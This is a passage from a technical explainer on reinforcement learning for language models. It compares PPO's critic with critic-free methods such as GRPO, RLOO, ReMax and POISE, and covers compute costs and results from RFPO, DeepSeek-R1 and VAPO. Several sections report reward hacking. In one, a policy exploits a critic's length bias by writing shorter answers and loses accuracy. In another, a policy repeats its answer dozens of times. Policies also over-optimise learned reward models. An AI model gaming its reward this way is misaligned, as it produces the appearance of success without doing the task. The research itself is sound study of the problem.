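When Li and colleagues used the critic's last prediction directly as the reward, the policy almost stopped reasoning, and its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points over the same period and by 32 points by step 230. Meanwhile, the critic's average overestimate of the true rate of correct answers grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

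The cause was the critic's bias against long responses. Lower scores for longer solutions were partly justified, because those solutions were wrong more often. But the critic also scored longer responses lower among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing less, without solving more problems. This run used an earlier policy and critic, but responses also shrank with the final pair, by 35% in 87 steps.

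RFPO corrects the score for length and then turns it into a yes-or-no decision:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the critic's last prediction, b is the length correction and τ is the threshold. To set b and τ, Li and colleagues sorted 512 rollouts labelled by the answer checker into ten groups by length. In each group they measured how far the average score was from the overall average, separately for correct and wrong responses, and used the mean of the two differences as b. Measuring correct and wrong responses separately removes much of the length effect but keeps the gap between them. They set τ at 0.5215, which gave a reward of 1 to the same proportion of rollouts as the checker had accepted. The rule agreed with the checker on 93.4% of the 512 rollouts.

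The threshold limits what the policy can gain from any remaining bias. Raising a corrected score from 0.6 to 0.9 by changing only the length would add 0.3 to a continuous reward, but it adds nothing with the threshold because both scores give a reward of 1.

Both parts were necessary. With a fixed threshold and no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. With a full length correction and no threshold, accuracy on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above ordinary PPO's best of 25.0%, but then fell to 16.2%. By that point the responses were a third longer, and the policy was restating its answer about 68 times in each one. With both parts in place, average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps.

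Even with the threshold, there is still an incentive to exploit the critic, because a wrong answer gains a full point if its score crosses the threshold. At the start of training, the reward accepted 0.5 to 1 percentage points more rollouts than the answer checker. By step 300 the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. This is a mild form of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. The critic's ability to rank rollouts did not decline noticeably, so occasionally resetting the threshold might be enough to correct the drift. Li and colleagues did not test that, but they found that using the checker for half the rollouts kept the gap to 1.3 points.

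### Scoring rollouts before they finish

A critic can also save some of the time spent waiting for long rollouts, because it can make a prediction at any token, while an answer checker can only evaluate a solution that has reached an answer. Li and colleagues tested this by lowering the length limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, which left about half of the rollouts unfinished.

| Method and length limit | GPU-hours for 300 steps | Average accuracy during training |
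|---|---|---|
| PPO, 5,120 tokens | 388 | 48.3% |
| PPO, 4,096 tokens | 327 | 46.6% |
| RFPO, 4,096 tokens | 264 | 47.6% |

The accuracy figures are averages over two mathematics benchmarks, on which the models could write up to 12,288 tokens. RFPO at the shorter limit used 32% fewer GPU-hours than PPO at the longer one and scored 0.7 points lower. At the same limit, RFPO was again faster because it had no critic update. Its generation was slower than PPO's, at 162 seconds compared with 135, because its responses stayed longer.

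The forecasts become unreliable if the cut comes too early. After 256 tokens, the critic could already tell easy problems from hard ones, but it was close to chance at comparing attempts at the same problem. When Li and colleagues set the limit at 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of rollouts finished. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on the benchmarks fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

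ByteDance had earlier used a critic to avoid waiting for long rollouts to finish, while keeping the answer checker. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), the policy writes up to 8,000 tokens of each rollout per step and continues the unfinished ones in the next step. The policy trains on the new tokens immediately, using the critic's predictions in place of the missing final reward. The critic trains only on finished rollouts and their true rewards. With a 32-billion-parameter policy and a limit of 24,000 tokens per rollout, this made training up to 2.5 times as efficient. A critic used this way can save more time in generation than it adds.

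### Cheaper critics for learned rewards

Freezing the critic yields a net saving sooner when the reward already comes from a learned model, because the developer has to train that model anyway. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model to predict its final score at every token, so that one frozen network could serve as both reward model and critic. For an 8-billion-parameter policy on eight H100 GPUs, this cut the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds and peak memory per GPU from 75.1 to 54.8 GB. The resulting policy scored about as well on a separate reward model as one trained with ordinary PPO.

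In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward model and critic with one frozen network, trained on the data normally used to train a reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, this cut step time from 70.2 to 48.0 seconds and memory from 79.0 to 60.5 GB per GPU. They warn that a frozen critic cannot adapt as the policy changes, so it may fail when the policy moves far from the critic's training data.

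These two experiments used networks of the same size as the running example, in which a trained critic has 128 GB of model state, or 16 GB on each of eight GPUs. Removing the critic saved 20.3 GB per GPU in Nikulkov's test and 18.5 GB in Huang and colleagues'. The 16 GB estimate is therefore slightly low, probably because training a critic also takes working memory.

Another option is to keep training the critic but make it smaller. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that one small critic guided a policy less well than a full-size critic did. But two 1.7-billion-parameter critics, trained to behave differently from each other, did better than a full-size critic for a 14-billion-parameter policy. They also cut peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per step.

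The table below applies these designs to the running example. Its times are Li and colleagues' measurements on eight A100 GPUs, scaled up in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens.

| Critic for an 8-billion-parameter policy | Added to a 10PT step | Added model state | Estimated added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size, trained | 8PT | 128 GB | 400 s |
| Full-size, frozen | 2PT | 16 GB | 80 s |
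| Two small critics, trained (1 billion parameters each) | 1.9PT | 31 GB | 100 s |

Over 1,000 steps, the trained full-size critic would use roughly 890 GPU-hours and the frozen one about 180. If the frozen critic also replaces a full-size reward model, it adds no compute or memory overall, because the reward model would have needed the same forward pass and the same amount of memory.

Developers usually discard the critic when training ends, but in *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), a critic left over from PPO helped pick the best of several finished solutions. It was less effective at this than a model trained to verify answers.

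## How DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 did without a critic or a learned reward model

A smaller or frozen critic still needs memory, a forward pass or some preparation. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups removed the critic and computed the baseline from other outputs for the same prompt. This eliminates one network but can require generating more outputs.

### ReMax and RLOO

In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued that PPO's critic solves a problem that language models mostly do not have. Predicting the outcome early helps in games and robotics tasks, where an episode can take a long time and the same action can lead to different results. With a language model, each new token simply extends the text, and the reward comes only at the end. A model with fewer than 10 billion parameters could usually finish a response within three seconds, so the developer could measure the reward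 instead of predicting it.

The simplest critic-free method is REINFORCE, which makes each response more or less probable in proportion to its reward. When Li, Xu and colleagues tried it on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the updates varied too much for the policy to improve. ReMax adds a baseline by having the policy write a second response to each prompt, this time always choosing the most probable token:

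advantage = r(sampled response) − r(greedy response)

The greedy response does not depend on which response the policy sampled, so subtracting its reward leaves the average update unchanged and reduces the variance of the updates.

The ReMax paper estimates that a PPO iteration takes one round of generation and two backward passes, while a ReMax iteration takes two rounds of generation and one backward pass. It reports timings for both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using four A100 GPUs and 45,000 samples of 512 tokens. PPO did not fit in GPU memory without offloading, which moves some of the data structures used in training out of that memory.

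| Method | Largest batch | Generation | Backward passes | Total for 45,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with offloading | 120 | 5.1 s | 52.9 s | 6.0 h |
| ReMax with offloading | 160 | 10.6 s | 25.8 s | 2.8 h |
| ReMax without offloading | 104 | 9.3 s | 10.9 s | 2.4 h |

With offloading, ReMax was 2.1 times as fast. Shorter iterations account for a factor of about 1.6 and larger batches for a factor of 1.3. The reported memory saving was about 50% in the first version of the paper and about 46% in the version published in 2024.

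ReMax's speedup depends on short outputs. Generation took only 9% of each PPO iteration, so doubling it added little. In the PPO run timed in *Unlocking the Critic*, ReMax would have removed the critic's 189 seconds but added up to 181 seconds of generation, leaving the step about as long as before. Mei and colleagues found that the two rounds of generation can run at the same time, which avoids some of the extra time.

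Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested a method that trains on every response it generates. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

advantage of response i = rᵢ − (average reward of the other k − 1 responses)

Without a critic, GRPO needs one fewer model than PPO, but it samples more responses for each prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained policy can do without a critic because it already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, which keeps the updates from varying too much. In their PPO runs, clipping, which limits large policy changes, took effect less than 5% of the time.

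GPT-4 judged RLOO's win rates to be 10 to 32 percentage points higher than PPO's on models of about 7 billion parameters, with RLOO sampling four responses per prompt. The largest gap may partly reflect a poor PPO run, whose responses averaged only 16.5 tokens compared with about 61 for RLOO. Two responses per prompt were nearly as good as four, with an average win rate of 61.3% compared with 61.9%, so RLOO could work with little extra sampling on these short chat and summarisation tasks.

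### How GRPO computes an advantage

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The paper gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A full-size critic takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last token.

For each question, the policy writes a group of G outputs, and the scorer gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The ideal baseline is the average reward the current policy would earn on that question, and the group's own average is an estimate of it. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

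Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the policy generates eight solutions, three of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

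RLOO would give the same correct solutions an advantage of 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 and the wrong ones 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. Both are 8/7 times GRPO's values before the division, so including a solution's own reward in the average changes only the scale of the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much weight each question gets. If only one of the eight solutions is correct, the division raises its advantage from 0.88 to 2.65. If four are correct, the division raises the advantage of each from 0.5 to 1. Questions that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves therefore gain weight relative to those in between.

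The update then works much as in PPO, with the same limit on how far one update can move the policy. GRPO does move the penalty for drifting from the reference model out of the reward and into the loss. For each token, the penalty is a fixed coefficient times

q − log q − 1, where q = (reference model's probability) / (policy's probability)

GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to a token, and positive otherwise. Computing it still takes a forward pass through the reference model, so GRPO removes only the critic.

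### The reward model in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeek still used a learned reward model to train DeepSeekMath, built on the model's 7-billion-parameter base version. The policy generated 64 outputs for each question, each limited to 1,024 tokens, and the training batch size was 1,024. If the batch size counts outputs, each step covered 16 questions. RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%, and on the harder MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

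Applied to the running example, this design needs 14PT per step, compared with 22PT for PPO with all four networks.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a way to keep the reward model current. The developer periodically trains it further on new outputs from the policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, and then makes the latest policy the new reference model. GRPO therefore does not remove the recurring work of maintaining a reward model.

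### Rules in place of a reward model

DeepSeek removed the reward model from reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained the project's first model, R1-Zero, from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 using only RL. The reward gave equal weight to an accuracy check and a format check. The accuracy check compared the final answer with a known one or ran code against test cases, and the format check confirmed that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. For R1, DeepSeek added the share of words in the intended language to the reward, because R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

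*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for avoiding neural reward models in reasoning tasks, including models that score individual steps. Policies learn to exploit them during large-scale RL, retraining them takes substantial compute, and they complicate training.

DeepSeek had direct evidence for the first reason. When its researchers trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. This happened in general training rather than reasoning training, but it is the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

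Saving compute looks like a weaker reason to avoid a learned reward model. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. The model has the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. One pass over the data would take at most about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 170 GPU-hours if each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Even at a quarter of that speed, it would take less than 1% of the GPU-hours reported for R1. Retraining the reward model for reasoning would take more resources because the outputs are longer and need new labels, but the training itself would probably still be a small part of R1's total GPU-hours.

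Rule-based rewards limit the problems a policy can train on. The reasoning data consisted of mathematics, programming, science and logic problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, the rule-based checks need no GPU memory but tend to be slow. DeepSeek's software hides the delay by running them while the GPUs generate and process other rollouts.

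DeepSeek-R1 went back to reward models for tasks that rules could not score. Its second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general prompts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training with preference rewards risked more exploitation of the reward models.

To build training data for the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. The 66,000 pairs it kept therefore required at least 264,000 comparisons. DeepSeek applied the resulting reward model only to the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to the reasoning as well as the answer. When the reasoning trace is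 long, the safety score therefore takes more compute than the helpfulness score, even though the two models are similar in size.

### What R1's training cost

The *Nature* supplement reports 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, which it prices at $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
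| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total excludes the cost of pretraining the base model and of preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Experiments can cost far more than the final run, as they did for Olmo 3, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model like R1 from scratch.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 GPUs in about 198 hours. Each step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. The full run used about 5.3 million rollouts at roughly 4 cents each, including generation, checking and training. The software generated a batch of 8,192 rollouts about every 18 minutes and divided it among 16 steps.

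A full-size critic would have added only about 25%, or $50,000, to the cost of training R1-Zero if generation took three quarters of the training time. This estimate uses a rough rule from the PPO timings in the previous section, that a full-size critic nearly doubles the time for everything except generation. DeepSeek also notes that PPO needs extra tuning runs, since in its own comparison PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning.

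Memory would have been a larger obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a critic with 671 billion parameters requires 10.7 terabytes for model state, about a quarter of the combined memory of 512 GPUs with 80 GB each. Each token uses only about one eighteenth of the parameters, so such a critic needs far more memory per operation than the one in the running example. DeepSeek's software can move a network out of GPU memory when its phase ends, which would have eased the memory problem but added transfer time.

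### Does GRPO halve the compute?

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) write in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that PPO's critic roughly doubles the compute needed for training. If so, dropping the critic would roughly halve it. The table compares this estimate with the running example and with three PPO steps timed in *Unlocking the Critic* and *ReDiPPO*, with the critic's measured time subtracted.

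| Measure | With critic | Without critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, rewards from a program | 18PT | 10PT | 44% |
| Same, without the old log-probability pass | 16PT | 8PT | 50% |
| Operations, with reward and reference models | 22PT | 14PT | 36% |
| State of the trained models | 256 GB | 128 GB | 50% |
| State of all models, with reward and reference models | 288 GB | 160 GB | 44% |
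| Step time, outputs up to 5,120 tokens | 582 s | 393 s | 32% |
| Step time, outputs up to 8,192 tokens | 1,840 s | 1,451 s | 21% |
| Step time, outputs up to 32,768 tokens | 9,629 s | 7,941 s | 18% |

The claim is accurate for trained model state and nearly accurate for operations. It is wrong for time in all three runs, and the error is larger when outputs are long, because removing the critic does not speed up generation. Scaling up the first run's results to the running example, removing the critic would cut the time per step on eight A100 GPUs from about 1,220 seconds to about 820, with generation taking about 380 seconds in both cases. A developer could gain somewhat more by using the freed memory for larger batches, as ReMax did.

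These comparisons also assume that PPO and GRPO use the same number of rollouts. PPO can learn from a single rollout per prompt, while GRPO needs several. If a developer switched from PPO with one rollout per prompt to GRPO with eight and kept the same prompts, the compute would rise from 18PT to 80PT, measured in the PT of the original batch. With the same prompts, GRPO uses fewer operations only if it needs less than 1.8 times as many rollouts as PPO. In practice, developers usually keep the total number of rollouts fixed and use fewer prompts in each batch, which also has disadvantages.

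### What a group baseline costs

Using fewer prompts makes each update noisier. Choi and colleagues consider a batch of B rollouts with m rollouts per prompt and derive the covariance of the update, a measure of how much it varies from batch to batch:

Cov = (1/B) Σ_w + (m/B) Σ_b

Here Σ_w is the variation among rollouts for the same prompt, and Σ_b is the variation between prompts. In the running example, increasing the rollouts per prompt from one to eight reduces the number of prompts from 1,024 to 128 and makes the second term eight times as large.

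To test this, they compared one and eight rollouts per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with equally accurate baselines. Eight rollouts gave noisier updates, especially when the prompts covered several subjects. The formula leaves out the more accurate baseline that GRPO gets from a larger group. For a question that the policy solves half the time, the average of eight rewards has a typical error of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for the average of 64.

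Groups in which every output gets the same reward also waste compute. If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the group contributes to learning only through the drift penalty. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this "advantage collapse". If the policy solves a question with probability p, this happens to a group of G outputs with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

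| Policy's success rate on the question | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups are therefore most useful on very hard or very easy questions, but they leave room for fewer questions in the batch. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and generates more until the batch is full. If half of all groups are uninformative, the running example needs 2,048 rollouts to get 1,024 useful ones. The extra generation adds only 2PT, for a total of 12PT, but it could add about 380 seconds to the step, nearly as much as the 400 or so that a full-size critic would have added. Choosing questions of suitable difficulty before training avoids much of this waste, although the right difficulty changes as the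 policy improves.

A critic can still provide a weak training signal for such groups. If it correctly predicts a 10% chance of success, each wrong solution has an advantage of about −0.1, even when every solution in the group is wrong.

GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage. In the group of eight, a correct solution might include 1,500 tokens on a dead end before the right method, and all of those tokens would get an advantage of 1.29. If a wrong solution's only mistake were an arithmetic slip in its last line, GRPO would still discourage all the sound reasoning before it. These errors tend to average out over many rollouts, but the policy may need more rollouts to learn which steps matter.

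How much the lack of a critic matters probably depends on the length of the task. Ahmadian and colleagues found that treating a whole response as one action worked at least as well as treating each token as a separate action, but their responses were short. DeepSeek argues that long reasoning is difficult for critics too, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, making the final reward hard to predict from a partial output. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that critic-free methods dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks.

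The original formula can also encourage long wrong answers, which take more compute to generate. *DeepSeekMath* averages the loss over the tokens in each output, so each token in a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens gets half the penalty of each token in one of 4,000. Verma credits the work on a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying and removing this bias towards length.

### Reading a baseline from the policy

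Choi and colleagues propose Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation (POISE), which trains a small linear model, called a probe, to predict the expected reward from a language model's hidden states. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and they often contain information about how difficult a problem is and whether the model is likely to solve it. POISE needs neither a second large network nor a large group of sampled answers.

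The probe uses the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt, the average over the last few tokens of the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter policy with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a linear probe on these inputs has only about 8,200 weights.

The policy writes two rollouts to each prompt, and the probe predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other:

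A₁ = r₁ − probe(rollout 2), A₂ = r₂ − probe(rollout 1)

The swap is necessary because a baseline that depends on the rollout it is applied to would bias the update. During training, the probe also learns to predict the other rollout's reward, using examples from the current step and a buffer of recent ones. Suppose both rollouts are correct and the probe predicts 0.6 from one and 0.7 from the other. The advantages are then 0.4 and 0.3, whereas both would be zero under GRPO.

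In tests on four policies with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, the probe's predictions were competitive with those of a separately trained critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which also used information from a finished rollout that this type of critic did not. Choi and colleagues then trained policies with 4 and 7 billion parameters on problems from six domains. With equal compute, POISE did better than DAPO with eight rollouts per prompt and RLOO with two. POISE also used two, so its improvement over RLOO came from the probe's predictions.

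The table compares the four sources of a baseline in the running example, with rewards from a program and 1,024 rollouts to train on.

| Source of the baseline | Rollouts per prompt | Prompts per step | Operations | State of trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size critic (PPO) | 1 | 1,024 | 18PT | 256 GB |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | 1, plus 1 greedy | 1,024 | 12PT | 128 GB |
| Group average (GRPO) | 8 | 128 | 10PT | 128 GB |
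| Probe on hidden states (POISE) | 2 | 512 | 10PT | 128 GB |

The probe itself adds too few operations to show in the table, but it needs the policy's hidden states from before the update. The old log-probability pass can supply these, so a developer using POISE may have to keep that pass where a GRPO run could skip it. Like GRPO, POISE gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and unlike a token-level critic, it cannot predict the reward of an unfinished rollout.

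## When a critic repays its cost, tested over 1,200 runs

A critic adds compute to every step, but it can still reduce total training compute if the policy learns as much from fewer rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, by researchers at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, tests this trade-off by comparing PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

### What the experiment varied

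In each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same training objective and trained on the same number of rollouts per update (the batch size). To compute advantages, GRPO usually compared 16 rollouts for each prompt, while PPO used a critic and one rollout per prompt. The team repeated the comparison at different batch sizes and on three kinds of task.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal |
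|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 and 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up and balances a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it moves a simulated runner. In the terminal tasks, a language model typed commands into a sandboxed computer, and hidden tests checked the result. The reward always came at the end of the episode. The team pretrained the language models' critics and gave those critics information hidden from the policy. They received the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks.

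The team also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. In the runs timed in *Unlocking the Critic*, a token's advantage was the final reward minus the critic's prediction. PPO can instead subtract that prediction from the critic's prediction at a later token, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 at the start of a passage and 0.7 at the end, but the solution later fails because of an unrelated slip and gets a reward of 0. The passage's advantage is −0.4 using the final reward and 0.3 using the later prediction. The second value is fairer if the passage brought the policy closer to the answer, but if the critic overrates such passages, the policy will learn to write more of them.

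PPO usually mixes the two approaches. The influence of later events on a token's advantage shrinks by a factor λ with each further token, and the team set

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

for a rollout of L tokens. At the first token of a long rollout, the actual outcome then has a weight of about e^(−1/α). The team tested α = 0.1, which gives the outcome almost no weight, α = 0.5, which gives it 14%, and α = 1.5, which gives it 51%. A smaller α therefore means heavier reliance on the critic.

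### Why the better method depends on batch size

Each batch gives an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction of change that would raise the expected reward fastest. Random sampling makes this estimate noisy, and a larger batch reduces the noise. A critic can also reduce the noise, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic adds bias. This error points the same way in every batch, so more rollouts cannot remove it.

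*To Critic Or Not To Critic* measures both effects by direction, because common optimisers largely ignore the length of the gradient. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of B rollouts, its expected value is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine between the method's average estimate and the true gradient, so bias lowers c. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-rollout estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. When B equals ν, the expected cosine is 71% of c. As B grows much larger than ν, the expected cosine rises toward c, its upper limit.

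If PPO has less noise and GRPO has less bias, the two curves can cross. Setting them equal gives the batch size above which GRPO has the better estimate:

B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

The subscripts P and G stand for PPO and GRPO. In a made-up example, GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. A PPO variant that relies heavily on its critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and one that relies on it lightly has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000.

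| Batch size | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

GRPO overtakes the heavy variant of PPO at about 2,170 rollouts and the light variant at about 8,260. Relying less on the critic reduces PPO's lead at small batch sizes but keeps it competitive at larger ones.

The team checked the formula on the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient estimate was always further from the true direction than GRPO's, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

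Longer tasks were noisier. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200, partly because a single reward at the end has to account for more actions, each of which adds random variation. The formula is less certain to hold for language models, because their rollouts come from slightly older policies and their optimisers rescale the gradient. The team did not measure c and ν closely enough in the language-model runs to test it.

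### Results at small and large batches

The training results mostly followed the predicted pattern. PPO led at the smallest batch size in every control setting except the shortest version of Pendulum. At the largest batch size, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. Against PPO with α = 0.1 in Pendulum, it took the lead at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 still led at 65,536.

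The language models showed the same tendency. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average scores on two terminal benchmarks, in per cent.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
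| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The running example is close to the mathematics setting with a batch of 1,024. At that batch size, a critic did not improve performance, and relying on it heavily lowered performance by two points. On the terminal tasks, PPO still had a clear lead at 512 rollouts, so a critic might be worth its compute at 1,024 if the rollouts were long agent episodes.

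### GPU-hours on the terminal tasks

With a batch of 128 and α = 0.5, PPO scored 33.8% on the terminal benchmarks using an estimated 91 H100 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch of 512 and an estimated 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. Both runs had 200 updates, so PPO used 25,600 rollouts and GRPO 102,400. PPO used 12.8 GPU-seconds per rollout and GRPO 12.0. PPO therefore used less compute because it needed a quarter as many rollouts, and its critic added little compute to each one. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours, so adding a critic can increase the total only slightly.

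At a batch size of 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute than the two PPO variants. Removing the critic would have saved a similar share of step time, 18–32%, in the PPO runs timed earlier.

The estimates leave out several costs:

- **Critic pretraining.** This took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks, and all the PPO runs shared the result. Charging all of it to the smallest run would raise the total from 91 to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342.
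- **Idle time.** The team priced generation at the fastest speed it measured in a replay, 1,583 tokens a second per GPU. In a real run, generators and trainers sometimes wait for each other.
- **Sandbox processors.** The cost of running the agents' commands grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would favour PPO at the smaller batch.

The evidence for a fourfold saving is weaker than the GPU-hours suggest. The team ran each terminal setting only once, and its error bars cover repeated evaluations of one trained model, not variation between training runs. The result also depends on the test. On 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, GRPO with a batch of 512 scored 61.5%, well above the 56.1% for PPO with a batch of 128. PPO with a batch of 512 scored 66.6% on those tasks, so the critic helped at equal batch sizes but did not fully make up for the smaller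 batch's fewer rollouts.

Because the number of updates was fixed, the runs also don't show whether GRPO could have done better with a small batch and more updates. Four times as many updates at a batch of 128 would have used about as many rollouts as the 512 run. The terminal critic could also see the grading tests, and the team did not train one without them. Hidden information of this kind made little difference in mathematics, where critics with and without it led to validation scores within 0.9 points of each other.

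### VAPO and the value of preparing a critic

Several other projects have tried to make the critic more accurate. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at ByteDance and introduced the length-adaptive λ described above. Ordinary PPO scored only 5 on the 2024 AIME because its critic failed and the policy stopped reasoning. VAPO scored 60, compared with 50 for the critic-free method DAPO.

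To find out which changes mattered, Yue and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Critic learns from partly bootstrapped targets | 33 |
| Fixed λ of 0.95 for the policy | 45 |
| Without extra imitation of correct solutions | 54 |
| One rollout per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| DAPO | 50 |

Pretraining the critic mattered most. The critic began as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only complete answers and tended to give unfinished ones low scores. To correct this, the team trained the critic for 50 steps on rollouts and their final rewards before updating the policy. A fixed λ of 0.95 causes a different problem on long solutions. Over 100 tokens, the final reward's weight falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the advantages depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

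The critic cannot account for all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its own correct solutions, and removing that training lowered the score by six points. VAPO also kept GRPO's group sampling, with 16 rollouts per prompt, which shows that a critic and group sampling can be useful together.

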